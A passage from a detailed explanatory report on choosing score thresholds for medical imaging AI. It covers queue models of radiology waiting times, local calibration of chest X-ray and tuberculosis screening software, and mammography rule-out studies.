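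This calculation works only if the scores are calibrated. A vendor's threshold of 0.060 on an uncalibrated score also implies a relative weighting of false alerts and missed cases, but the hospital can't work it out from the threshold alone. It would have to count the extra false alerts for each extra case found when the threshold moves, and it can do this only if the vendor lets it see or change the scores.

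## Queue models and simulations of delayed reading

In triage, radiologists still read every scan, so the threshold determines which patients wait less and which wait longer. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate both changes in waiting time from how often scans arrive, how long they take to read, how many radiologists are working and what share of scans the software flags.

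### One radiologist, two priority classes

Suppose one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random, one every 12.5 minutes on average. A read takes 10 minutes on average, so the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. Reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reads are short and a few are very long. The expected time remaining in a read is always 10 minutes, however long it has already lasted.

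If the radiologist takes scans in order of arrival, the average wait before a read begins is 10 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 40 minutes. Scans wait this long even though the radiologist is idle a fifth of the time, because random arrivals come in clusters.

Triage splits the line in two. Flagged scans go ahead of all unflagged ones, and the radiologist finishes the scan in hand before starting another. When a flagged scan arrives, there is an 80% chance that a read is in progress with an average of 10 minutes left, which adds 8 minutes to the expected wait. Any flagged scans already in line add a little more. If a is the alert rate, the average waits in minutes are:

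Flagged scans: 8/(1 − 0.8a)

Unflagged scans: 40/(1 − 0.8a)

*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version for any number of priority classes.

With 10% of scans flagged, flagged scans wait about 9 minutes and the rest about 43. With 40% flagged, they wait about 12 minutes and the rest about 59. The average over all scans is 40 minutes in both cases, because changing the reading order doesn't change the amount of work.

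A diseased scan that the software fails to flag waits with the healthy ones. If the software flags 10% of scans, the missed scan waits 3 or 4 minutes longer than it would have without triage. If it flags 40%, the missed scan waits about 19 minutes longer. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the number of missed scans but makes each one wait longer.

The average wait for all diseased scans is the flagged wait times the sensitivity, plus the unflagged wait times the share missed. The table shows this average for the two thresholds in the invented batch of 1,000 head CTs, and for a hypothetical third that catches every bleed by flagging 40% of scans.

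| Sensitivity | Alert rate | Wait if flagged | Wait if unflagged | Average wait for all bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4.6% | 8.3 min | 41.5 min | 13.3 min |
| 95% | 11.7% | 8.8 min | 44.1 min | 10.6 min |
| 100% | 40% | 11.8 min | 58.8 min | 11.8 min |

Raising sensitivity from 85% to 95% shortens the average wait for patients with bleeds, despite the extra false alerts. Raising it further to 100% lengthens the average wait, because the queue of flagged cases becomes so long that the delay to the other patients with bleeds outweighs the benefit of finding the last few.

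The best threshold also depends on how busy the radiologist is. At 95% load, the average wait without triage is 190 minutes, and patients left at the back of the line wait far longer. Patients with bleeds wait an average of 15 minutes at the threshold for 100% sensitivity, against 21 minutes at 95% sensitivity. A heavier load therefore favours a lower threshold here, the opposite of what happened when each alert took extra checking time, because a false alert now makes other patients wait longer instead. At 95% load with 40% flagged, the unflagged patients wait about five hours.

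### A chest X-ray worklist in Hamburg

These formulas assume that scans arrive at the same average rate day and night. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) built a more realistic simulation of the worklist at a Hamburg university hospital in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. They took the timing of arrivals and reports from 1,408 examinations, so it included night shifts, breaks and backlogs. They used another 600 X-rays to estimate how common eight findings were. Two radiologists ranked the findings by urgency, with pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) at the top. The researchers took the error rates from neural networks and had a virtual radiologist read about a million X-rays.

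To choose the operating point, the team tried a range of false-positive rates for pneumothorax. A rate of 5% gave the shortest average turnaround, the time until the report was finished. They used 5% for the other seven findings as well, because trying every combination of thresholds would have taken too much computing. The paper describes the resulting false-negative rate as around 20% for most findings, but its table gives 18% for pneumothorax and a range from 14% for fluid around the lungs to 49% for masses and foreign objects.

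Average turnaround for pneumothorax fell from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, close to the 30.3 minutes that a perfect classifier would have achieved. Average turnaround for normal X-rays rose from 80.2 to 113.9 minutes. The longest turnaround for a pneumothorax also rose, from 890 to 1,178 minutes, because X-rays the network missed went to the end of the list.

A lower threshold did not solve this problem. When the team cut the false-negative rate to 5% for every finding, the longest turnaround for pneumothorax grew to 1,293 minutes and the average hardly changed. The lower threshold had raised the false-positive rate to 20% for pneumothorax and 78% for foreign objects. A million X-rays would include about 38,000 pneumothoraces, so a 5% miss rate still leaves about 1,900 unflagged, and a single unflagged case in a long backlog is enough to set the maximum turnaround.

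To solve this, the team set a maximum waiting time. Any X-ray that passed the limit moved to the front of the list, whatever the network had predicted. With the 5% false-positive rate restored, this cut the longest turnaround for pneumothorax to 979 minutes and raised the average only to 38.5 minutes. If the limit is too short, most X-rays will reach it and the list will return to order of arrival.

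The network is now old, and Baltruschat and colleagues expected it to do worse on the hospital's patients, mostly inpatients, than on the mainly outpatient X-rays used to train it. A better network would miss fewer cases, but the limit would still be useful, because even with a perfect classifier, the longest turnaround for a foreign object, the least urgent finding, was over 2,000 minutes.

### QuCAD and the condition with no tool

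Researchers at the FDA have since built QuCAD, a general calculator for triage software. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, describe its inputs: prevalence, sensitivity, specificity, the arrival rate, the number of radiologists, their reading times and the share of emergency cases that go first regardless of the software. QuCAD estimates how much sooner, on average, radiologists reach diseased scans, including those the software missed.

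Unlike the worked example, QuCAD assumes that radiologists interrupt an unflagged scan when a flagged one arrives and return to it later. With one radiologist, 10-minute reads, 80% load, 10% prevalence, 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity, it predicts a saving of about 36 of the original 40 minutes. If the radiologist finished the current scan first, the formulas above would give a saving of about 29 minutes. At 30% load, triage can save little because the average wait without it is only about 4 minutes.

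QuCAD covers only the disease that the software looks for. Mastrianni and colleagues extended it into multi-QuCAD, which covers several tools and diseases in one queue. Their main example is a queue of brain scans with three urgent conditions: a blocked large artery, subdural haemorrhage and subarachnoid haemorrhage. One tool looks for blocked arteries and another for subdural haemorrhage, but none looks for subarachnoid haemorrhage. Each tool has the average accuracy of FDA-cleared products.

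In the simulations, patients with blocked arteries or subdural haemorrhage waited much less, while those with subarachnoid haemorrhage waited longer. With the study's 30-minute reads and an 80% load, the formulas from the worked example give an average wait of 120 minutes without triage. With both tools running, the average falls below 40 minutes for the first two conditions but rises to about 140 for subarachnoid haemorrhage. The scenario is somewhat artificial, because products such as Annalise-AI's also detect subarachnoid bleeding, but any other urgent condition without a tool would be delayed in the same way.

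False alerts can offset this delay. The subdural tool also analyses scans showing subarachnoid haemorrhage, and it flags more of them by mistake at a lower threshold. When Mastrianni and colleagues lowered the threshold far enough, the delay for patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage became a time saving, but patients with subdural haemorrhage lost part of theirs. These alerts are errors for a tool meant to detect subdural haemorrhage, but they move patients who urgently need a radiologist up the queue.

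One tool's threshold also affects how long another tool's patients wait. When the subdural tool was at its usual setting and the artery tool's threshold was so high that it flagged nothing, patients with blocked arteries waited longer than they would have with no software, because flagged subdural scans went ahead of them. A department can rank the alerts so that radiologists read every scan flagged for a blocked artery before any flagged for subdural haemorrhage. This saves more time for patients with blocked arteries, but if the artery tool's threshold is low, its false alerts go ahead of patients who have a subdural haemorrhage.

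Mastrianni and colleagues have not yet been able to test multi-QuCAD against clinical data. Such a test would need timestamps and diagnoses for every condition on a worklist. They also assume that the tools' errors are independent and that a patient has at most one of the conditions on each type of scan.

### Predicted and measured savings for pulmonary embolism

The original QuCAD has had one such test. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) compared its predictions with records from the University of Chicago, where radiologists used an Aidoc tool to prioritise chest CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The records covered 4,694 scans from the 23 months before the tool was installed and 6,558 from the 29 months after. The researchers measured turnaround from the end of the scan to the first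 preliminary report, and compared it only for patients who had an embolism.

| | Before | After | Measured saving (95% confidence interval) | Predicted saving (95% range of simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 8 am to 5 pm | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min (23.2 to 38.1) |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min (1.8 to 2.6) |

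Both predictions fall within the confidence intervals of the measured savings, but the test is weaker than it looks because QuCAD requires the number of radiologists on duty as an input, and the records did not contain it. Radiologists there said it was typically three or four. The predictions in the table assume three; with four, the predicted saving in working hours is close to zero.

The study's figures show why one radiologist makes such a difference. In working hours, a scan arrived every 2.17 minutes and took about 6.2 minutes to read, so three radiologists would be busy about 95% of the time and four about 71%. Outside working hours, three would be busy only about 64% of the time, so there was little waiting time to save.

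The measured savings are uncertain too. Thompson and colleagues excluded 5,327 of 16,579 scans because their recorded report times were earlier than their scan times. Staff entered the scan times by hand, and similar mistakes probably affect some of the remaining scans. They expect little effect on the difference between periods because they treated both the same way. But the later period ran from about December 2019 to April 2022, which included most of the first two years of the pandemic, and workload or staffing may have changed for reasons unrelated to the software.

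Differences in workload may also explain why earlier studies disagree. Thompson and colleagues cite one study that found a significant 12-minute saving for pulmonary embolism and two that found no significant change. For embolisms found on scans done for other reasons, one hospital's median turnaround fell from 7,772 minutes to 148, while another study found no significant change.

The Chicago records also suggest that the threshold may not have mattered much there. CT scans for pulmonary embolism made up only 2% or 3% of what these radiologists read, so flagging every one would barely have delayed the rest. By QuCAD's logic, reading all of these scans first would have served embolism patients at least as well as using the software, which misses about one in ten. The threshold matters more when the scans a tool analyses make up much of the worklist, as in the Hamburg simulation, or when several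 tools move scans to the front of the same worklist.

### What the models leave out

The largest omission is any change in how radiologists respond to alerts. In QuCAD, radiologists interrupt their work for every alert, no matter how many earlier ones were false, but at the Melbourne trauma centre some radiologists never used the software. A threshold that minimises waiting in a model could produce so many false alerts that radiologists stop following the list, and the predicted reduction in waiting would disappear.

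The models also assume that an alert does not change how long a scan takes to read. Small changes in reading time can matter more than the order of the queue. In the worked example, adding one minute to every read raises the load from 80% to 88% and doubles the average wait, from 40 to about 81 minutes. Taking one minute off every read cuts the average wait to about 23 minutes. Extra reading time caused by false alerts could therefore cancel much of the time triage saves.

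In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice, at least four weeks apart. They worked first in order of arrival without AI, then with an AI-ordered worklist and a tool that drafted the reports. The median time to report an X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and for those classed as normal it fell to 12 seconds.

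The average time from the start of a reading session to a finished report fell from 876 to 82 minutes. The average also fell sharply for normal X-rays, which reordering alone would have delayed, so faster reporting must account for much of the change. These times exclude any wait before the session, so they don't measure how long patients waited. The study also did not assess diagnostic accuracy, so it can't show whether radiologists overlooked more in 12 seconds than they had in 2 minutes.

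## Retrospective tests of separate thresholds by finding and patient group

Queue models use a tool's sensitivity and alert rate as inputs, but both depend on the patients. Tests on stored images can measure how much. Counting the alerts at each threshold is easy, but establishing which patients had the disease is much harder because a radiologist has to read the images again.

### Inpatients and outpatients in Munich

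At LMU University Hospital in Munich, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) found a way to test thresholds mostly without rereading X-rays. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, they tested a chest X-ray model that was not yet on sale. The model gives separate scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), consolidation that suggests pneumonia, pneumothorax and lung nodules. The developer had set one threshold per finding for all patients, and the team wanted to know whether inpatients and outpatients needed different ones.

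They used two collections of images. The first held 563 X-rays from an emergency department, picked so that each finding was common enough to study. Six readers with 2 to 17 years of experience rated every image for each finding on a scale from 0 (no suspicion) to 4 (certain). In the main analysis, any rating above 0, including "unlikely", counted as disease, but nodules counted only if the reader also wanted a CT scan. The team could use these readings to calculate the model's sensitivity at any threshold.

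The second collection contained all 15,786 upright chest X-rays the hospital took in 2018. Of these, 11,900 came from inpatients and 3,619 from outpatients, and the team left out the other 267. Nobody needed to read these images at this stage, because counting alerts doesn't require a diagnosis. For each threshold, the team paired the sensitivity from the first collection with the alert rate among inpatients or outpatients in the second.

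They then lowered each threshold as long as each extra percentage point of sensitivity raised the alert rate by no more than one percentage point. This gave eight thresholds, one for each finding in each group. As a check, a radiologist who had not taken part in the first reading examined 400 of the routine images, 200 from each group.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the developer's threshold and the second is for the group's own threshold. Sensitivity and specificity come from the 400 checked images, and the alert rates come from the whole year.

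| Finding and group | Cases among 200 | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, outpatients | 47 | 0.145 → 0.009 | 46.8% → 87.2% | 98.0% → 69.3% | 10.6% → 44.0% |
| Effusion, inpatients | 93 | 0.145 → 0.033 | 76.3% → 93.5% | 88.8% → 66.4% | 40.6% → 59.1% |
| Consolidation, outpatients | 47 | 0.185 → 0.044 | 53.2% → 97.9% | 86.9% → 29.4% | 18.2% → 69.9% |
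| Consolidation, inpatients | 58 | 0.185 → 0.090 | 58.6% → 82.8% | 85.2% → 58.5% | 33.8% → 56.8% |
| Pneumothorax, outpatients | 5 | 0.208 → 0.079 | 80.0% → 80.0% | 96.4% → 74.4% | 4.6% → 20.4% |
| Pneumothorax, inpatients | 25 | 0.208 → 0.191 | 76.0% → 76.0% | 90.3% → 89.7% | 12.4% → 13.9% |
| Nodules, outpatients | 16 | 0.089 → 0.022 | 81.3% → 93.8% | 77.7% → 32.6% | 26.9% → 65.4% |
| Nodules, inpatients | 11 | 0.089 → 0.186 | 90.9% → 90.9% | 68.3% → 82.0% | 38.7% → 22.0% |

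The developer's threshold missed more than half of the effusions in outpatients. Among the 200 outpatients in the check, the lower threshold found 19 more effusions and added 44 false alerts, or about 2.3 for each extra effusion. That is a modest burden if a radiologist will read the image anyway.

The team's method raised the threshold for nodules in inpatients, which would have cut alerts over the year from 4,607 to 2,613. In the check, the higher threshold removed 26 false alerts, and the model still flagged 10 of the 11 nodules. With so few nodules, the confidence interval for that sensitivity runs from 73.9% to 100%. The hospital could therefore be confident of getting fewer alerts, but it could not be sure that the higher threshold would miss no extra nodules.

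The other changes look less attractive. For nodules in outpatients, the lower threshold found two more cases among the 200 patients but added 83 false alerts. For pneumothorax in outpatients, the lower threshold more than quadrupled the alert rate, but the model caught four of the five cases at both thresholds. Five cases are too few to show whether the lower threshold helps.

The team also set each finding's threshold separately, without limiting the total number of alerts. At the outpatient thresholds, 69.9% of outpatient X-rays would carry an alert for consolidation, so the share with an alert for any finding would be at least that high.

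Rudolph and colleagues define their "optimized" thresholds as the upper limit of how sensitive the software could justifiably be made, and they do not recommend using all of them. A department could instead use the graph of sensitivity against alert rate to choose a point between the developer's threshold and that limit.

### What the Munich rule optimises

Rudolph and colleagues present their rule as an improvement on Youden's index, which does not account for how common a disease is. A short derivation, not taken from their paper, shows that the two methods are more similar than they appear.

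Let π be the prevalence, S the sensitivity and F the false-positive rate. Then:

Alert rate = π × S + (1 − π) × F

Suppose that a slightly lower threshold raises S by ΔS and F by ΔF. The rule allows this step if the alert rate rises by no more than the sensitivity does:

π × ΔS + (1 − π) × ΔF ≤ ΔS

Subtracting π × ΔS from both sides and dividing by (1 − π) leaves:

ΔF ≤ ΔS

The rule does not depend on prevalence. It lowers the threshold as long as sensitivity rises by at least as much as specificity falls. On an ROC curve of the usual shape, it stops at the threshold where Youden's index is highest.

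The nodule threshold was 0.186 for inpatients and 0.022 for outpatients. A difference in prevalence alone cannot explain this gap. The derivation assumes that the ROC curve from the 563 selected images also holds for the routine ones, and if it did, the rule would give both groups the same threshold even if disease were ten times as common among inpatients. The scores of patients with nodules, patients without them, or both must therefore be distributed differently in the two groups.

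The results from the 400 checked images support this. At the developer's threshold for effusion, sensitivity was 76.3% in inpatients and 46.8% in outpatients, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The sensitivity measured on the selected images therefore cannot have been accurate for both groups. Inpatients may have had larger effusions, which are easier to detect. Specificity was 88.8% in inpatients and 98.0% in outpatients. Inpatients without an effusion often have something else visible on the image, and the paper's examples include recent surgery and pacemakers.

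When the curve does not carry over, prevalence affects the result again, but the result is hard to interpret because the rule then trades off sensitivity in one set of patients against alerts in another.

Even if the curve did carry over, the rule would be open to Smits's objection to Youden's index, that the weight it gives a missed case depends on how common the disease is. The rule allows up to 40 extra alerts for each extra case found in outpatients, where the estimated prevalence of pneumothorax is 2.5%, but only eight in inpatients, where the prevalence is 12.5%. It therefore treats missing a pneumothorax as five times as bad in an outpatient as in an inpatient, although nobody in Munich decided that it should.

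### Did each group do best at its own threshold?

Since the rule in effect aims for the highest Youden index, each group should score higher on that index at its own threshold than at the other group's. The sensitivities and specificities in Rudolph and colleagues allow a check:

| Finding and group | Developer's threshold | Outpatient threshold | Inpatient threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, outpatients | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
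| Effusion, inpatients | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Consolidation, outpatients | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Consolidation, inpatients | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Pneumothorax, outpatients | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Pneumothorax, inpatients | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Nodules, outpatients | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Nodules, inpatients | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

In outpatients, the outpatient threshold gave a better result than the inpatient threshold only for effusion. The inpatient threshold was better for the other three findings, each time by more than 0.2. A group's own threshold was the best of the three thresholds only for effusion in outpatients and nodules in inpatients.

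The rule seems to have set the outpatient thresholds too low. One likely reason is the broad definition of disease. If a finding that a reader rated "unlikely" counts as a case, the model has to flag very faint shadows, which get low scores, to gain sensitivity. The radiologist who read the 400 images may have ignored many of these shadows. Rudolph and colleagues found that stricter definitions led to higher thresholds when they used Youden's index, so the definition of a case can matter as much as the method for choosing the threshold.

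The Munich data therefore support changing the threshold for some findings more clearly than they support setting separate thresholds for patient groups. If the hospital used the inpatient threshold for effusion in everyone, sensitivity in outpatients would still rise from 46.8% to 63.8%, and 22.5% of their X-rays would raise an alert, compared with 44.0% at the lower outpatient threshold. A department more worried about missed effusions could prefer the lower threshold.

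Setting thresholds by finding also assumes that the software's labels match what clinicians are looking for. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* reports which outputs of a commercial chest X-ray product best predicted an urgent suspicion of lung cancer. Outputs that doctors associate with cancer, such as "mass" and "mediastinal widening", performed weakly, while the tuberculosis output did unexpectedly well. Statistical combinations of outputs predicted it better than a list picked by experts, even after the researchers calibrated the list's vendor-derived thresholds on local patients. A hospital that lowered the threshold for "mass" to find more cancers might gain little.

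### A lower threshold for primary care in Singapore

A primary care clinic sees healthier patients than a hospital, and a doctor there may send a patient home before a radiologist has read the X-ray. In *How threshold customisation affects the performance of a multiclass X-ray AI model*, Sim, Lin and colleagues in Singapore (2026) examined whether a commercial model's default threshold was safe for primary care. They selected 816 X-rays from two clinics and a hospital to cover the findings that primary care doctors often see, and ran the model on them.

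Lowering the threshold from the default of 0.15 to 0.10 raised sensitivity from 87.3% to 93.2% and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged X-rays that are normal) from 87.0% to 91.3%. Specificity at 0.10 was 71.7%. The team judged the extra false alerts acceptable because the clinics most wanted to avoid missing cases.

These figures imply that about half the X-rays were abnormal and that specificity at the default threshold was about 85%. At the lower threshold, the AI found about 24 more abnormal X-rays and gave about 56 more false alerts, or 2.3 for each extra abnormal X-ray found. In a clinic where 20% of X-rays are abnormal, the same change would add about nine false alerts for each extra abnormal X-ray found. The negative predictive value would be higher, at about 98%, but more than half of the alerts would be false.

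One clinic in Singapore put the lower threshold into use in January 2025. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) describe how it worked. If the software classified an X-ray as normal, the doctor could act on that result at once, and a radiologist reported the X-ray by the next day. If the software classified it as abnormal, a radiologist reported it the same day. The clinic could therefore have to call a patient back if the software missed a case.

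Between May and July 2025, the software flagged 410 of 587 X-rays (69.8%) as abnormal. It would have flagged about 61% of the test set, even though that set was selected to include many abnormal images. With the same sensitivity and specificity as in the test, the software would have flagged 69.8% only if 64% of the clinic's patients had abnormal X-rays, which is hard to believe of a primary care clinic. If the true share was 25%, specificity in live use was only about 38%.

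The choice of test images may explain part of the gap. Sim and colleagues left out X-rays with findings the model doesn't support, such as bone abnormalities and medical devices, but a working clinic gets those too. Old scars and other harmless changes may also have triggered alerts. Kuang and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors who had used the software, and some thought it overcalled abnormalities. The clinic could have spotted the problem before launch by running the software on a few hundred consecutive X-rays and counting the alerts. The Munich team did this with a year's worth of X-rays.

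### Local cut-offs in tuberculosis screening

Tuberculosis programmes have more experience than most hospitals with setting their own thresholds. In many of them, software scores each chest X-ray, often from 0 to 100, and people at or above the threshold give sputum for a laboratory test. The threshold determines how many tests the laboratory runs and how many people with tuberculosis are not tested.

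The World Health Organization (WHO) advises programmes to calibrate the threshold locally before they start. It also advises them to keep monitoring how well the scores agree with human readers and laboratory results, and what share of X-rays the software sends for further investigation. WHO's research programme on tropical diseases has published a calibration toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. In its slides, the Stop TB Partnership also lists simpler options, beginning with "set and forget", and warns that no single threshold gives the same results across products, product versions and uses.

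A rural South African survey shows the risk of using a threshold without local calibration. According to *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (2021), the survey team began its pilot at a threshold of 60, which earlier studies suggested would catch more than 80% of active tuberculosis. A radiologist later found abnormal lungs on 198 of the pilot's X-rays, of which the software had flagged only 54. Staff had to collect sputum at home from 109 people they had wrongly sent away, and they could not reach another 22. The earlier studies may have been right about sensitivity, since abnormal lungs are not always tuberculous. But the team wanted sputum from everyone with abnormal lungs, and it had borrowed a threshold meant for detecting active tuberculosis.

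WHO's toolkit requires a full research study, which many programmes cannot afford. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) describe a cheaper method in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*. Médecins Sans Frontières was screening people from a truck in Tondo, a poor and crowded district of Manila. Before the programme used the software, radiologists had sent 35% of people for a sputum test. The team ran the software on 641 X-rays from that period and found that the same share would be sent for testing at a threshold of about 27. They started at 25 as a precaution.

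The laboratory could take 30 referrals a day from the software, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the referral rate had to stay at or below about 35%. After two weeks it was 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Nearly eight months later, they found that only 1.5% of tests were positive among people who scored 28 to 31, compared with 3.5% among those who scored 32 to 35. They therefore raised the threshold again, to 32.

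The table shows what other thresholds would have done during the period when the actual threshold was 28. The last column gives the number of tests avoided for each extra case missed, compared with the row above.

| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Tests saved per extra case missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 57 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 30 |
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 10 |

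The team raised the threshold to 32 but no higher, in effect deciding that finding one more case was worth 30 tests but not 57. Carnimeo and colleagues considered the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 unacceptable because it would have missed 88 of the 340 cases (26%).

The real share of missed cases would be higher at every threshold, because people who scored below 28 gave sputum only if they had symptoms or a radiologist overrode the software. The 340 cases leave out anyone else with tuberculosis and a score below 28. Programmes often have this problem, because testing everyone is expensive. *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues, 2024) used data from prevalence surveys to set thresholds when not everyone had been tested. A cheaper check is to test a random sample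 of people with low scores.

The Manila project used one threshold for everyone over 15, although there are reasons to vary it by patient group. The Stop TB Partnership notes that products perform differently in older people and in people with HIV, depending on the data used to develop them. Carnimeo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kagujje and colleagues, which found that the software version used in Manila did worse among people previously treated for tuberculosis because the disease had changed the shape and texture of their lungs.

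It isn't obvious which way to move the threshold for these patients. If healed scars raise the scores of healthy people, a higher threshold would prevent many false alerts. But people who have had tuberculosis are more likely than others to get it again, and a higher threshold could miss those cases. HIV can lower scores, because tuberculosis often looks less typical on the X-rays of people with advanced HIV infection. A lower threshold might find more of these cases but lead to more tests. Carnimeo and colleagues could not examine this because they had no reliable data on who had HIV.

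### Choosing and testing a threshold on too few cases

Setting separate thresholds by HIV status, previous tuberculosis, sex and three age bands would have split the Manila project's 340 cases into 24 groups, with an average of only 14 cases each.

A threshold chosen on a few cases usually performs better on those cases than on new patients. Suppose an analyst has five patients with the disease in a group and sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores. Sensitivity in this sample is 100%, but the expected sensitivity in new patients is five-sixths, or 83%. This is because the five scores divide the scale into six intervals, one of which lies below the threshold, and the score of the next patient with the disease is equally likely to fall into any of them.

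The same reasoning gives the other rows in the table. It assumes that new patients resemble the old ones, so the loss could be larger in practice.

| Cases used to set the threshold | Cases missed in the sample | Sensitivity in the sample | Expected sensitivity in new patients | Chance that true sensitivity is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 83% | 33% |
| 16 | 1 | 94% | 88% | 14% |
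| 100 | 10 | 90% | 89% | Under 1% |

The Munich team's 400 checked images included five outpatients with pneumothorax and 16 with nodules. The team chose its thresholds on other images, so they were not fitted to these few cases.

Testing thresholds on the images used to choose them also favors separate thresholds over a shared one. If an analyst picks the best threshold for each group, the result on those images can't be worse than with a shared threshold, because the shared threshold was an option for every group. Even splitting patients by month of birth would seem to help. Only new images can show a loss, as in the Munich check, where outpatients fared better at the inpatient threshold than at their own for three of the four findings.

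An analyst with few images can split them repeatedly, each time choosing the threshold on one part and testing it on the rest, as the developers of CARE-X did. This gives a fairer estimate but doesn't add cases. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 patients with the disease. At the Munich prevalence of 2.5%, a radiologist would have to read about 5,500 outpatient X-rays to find that many with a pneumothorax, and the hospital took 3,619 upright chest X-rays of outpatients in the year.

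Deliberately collecting known cases is quicker. The 563 images selected in Munich included 58 pneumothoraces and 47 nodules. But all the images came from emergency outpatients, and the effusion results showed how much sensitivity can differ between groups at the same threshold.

Another option is to fit one model to all patients instead of splitting the data into groups. In *Breaking the threshold*, Geric, Tavaziva and colleagues (2024) developed multivariable models for tuberculosis as an alternative to a single cut-off on the X-ray score. Such a model can combine the score with patient characteristics, such as age or HIV status, to estimate the probability of disease. Data from every patient help to estimate how the score relates to disease, so each group's data are needed only to estimate how that group differs. A programme can then apply a single threshold to the probability, but it still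 needs enough cases in each group to check that the probabilities are accurate.

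## Retrospective tests of ruling out normal scans and referring uncertain ones

In Manila, most people whose X-rays scored below the threshold went home without a sputum test. Rule-out similarly saves radiologists' time by not having them read low-scoring scans. Breast screening is an obvious place to try it, because fewer than one mammogram in 100 shows cancer.

### One threshold or two

With one threshold, the software reports every scan that scores below it as normal, and radiologists read the rest. A two-threshold system also acts alone on the highest-scoring scans, for example by recalling a woman for further tests, and radiologists read only the scans in between.

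The expected-cost rule needs a small change for rule-out, because reading a scan helps only if the radiologist would spot the disease. Suppose that a scan with a given score shows cancer with probability p, and that a radiologist would spot a share s of the cancers at that score. With V the value of finding a cancer, t the minutes a reading takes and λ the value of a minute, reading is worthwhile when:

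p × s × V > λ × t

If radiologists would spot only half of the cancers among low-scoring scans, the threshold for reading those scans doubles. False recalls raise the threshold further, because an unread scan can't lead to a false recall.

Retrospective tests can estimate s from past readings. The simulation in *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms* used 26,540 test mammograms. It counted mammograms scored below the threshold as negative and kept the original radiologist's decision for the others. This method shows which cancers the radiologist found but the software would have skipped. It doesn't show how radiologists would read if they knew the software had removed the easy cases.

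### The 2019 mammography study

Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, tested a commercial system, Transpara, on about 2,650 mammograms, 653 of them with cancer. The system scores each examination from 1 to 10, and its developers set the scale so that each score covers about a tenth of normal examinations. Ruling out scores of 5 or less would have reduced the reading workload by 47% but excluded 7% of the cancers from reading. Ruling out only scores of 1 and 2 would have reduced the workload by 17% and excluded 1% of the cancers.

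The mammograms came from nine earlier experiments in which 101 radiologists had rated them. To simulate rule-out, the researchers changed every rating of an excluded examination to the lowest possible suspicion and recalculated the radiologists' average area under the ROC curve. They accepted a fall of up to 0.05. Every threshold except 9, the highest, met this criterion.

That test is too lenient to help choose a threshold. At a threshold of 9, radiologists would have read only examinations that scored 10, which included 72.5% of the cancers. The rest would have gone unread, yet the area under the curve fell by only 2%. Radiologists had missed some of those cancers anyway, and excluding examinations also removed false positives.

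About half of the examinations came from ordinary clinical practice, not screening, and doctors had found some of the cancers by touch, ultrasound or other means. In the original experiments, none of the six radiologists who read the scan of one low-scoring cancer recalled the woman. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues therefore think their figures may overstate how many screen-detected cancers rule-out would miss.

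A newer study gives a somewhat better tradeoff. AI assigned screening mammograms to low, intermediate or elevated risk, and 94.0% of cancers fell in the upper two groups (Imaging Technology News, 2025). The low-risk group made up 58.2% of standard 2D mammograms (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Ruling it out would therefore leave 58% of mammograms unread, including those with 6% of the cancers. This threshold might suit rule-out, but it would be useless for deciding whom to recall, because the software acting alone would recall the other 41.8% of women, compared with 7.2% for the radiologists.

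### Cancers that radiologists would have found

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, separated the cancers that software rules out from those that a radiologist would have found. They ran Mirai, an open-source model that estimates breast cancer risk, on 114,229 screening mammograms from one US centre. Doctors had diagnosed cancer within a year of the mammogram in 864 cases, and the original radiologists had recalled 716 of them.

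The table is based on their counts. The last column gives the readings saved for each additional recalled cancer lost, compared with the row above (or with reading everything).

| Threshold | Reading saved | Cancers ruled out | Of these, recalled by radiologists | False recalls avoided | Readings saved per recalled cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.9% | 3 | 2 | 593 | about 5,600 |
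| 0.05 | 36.0% | 49 | 30 | 2,444 | about 1,100 |
| 0.10 | 56.0% | 123 | 75 | 4,109 | about 510 |
| 0.20 | 74.6% | 223 | 141 | 5,803 | about 320 |

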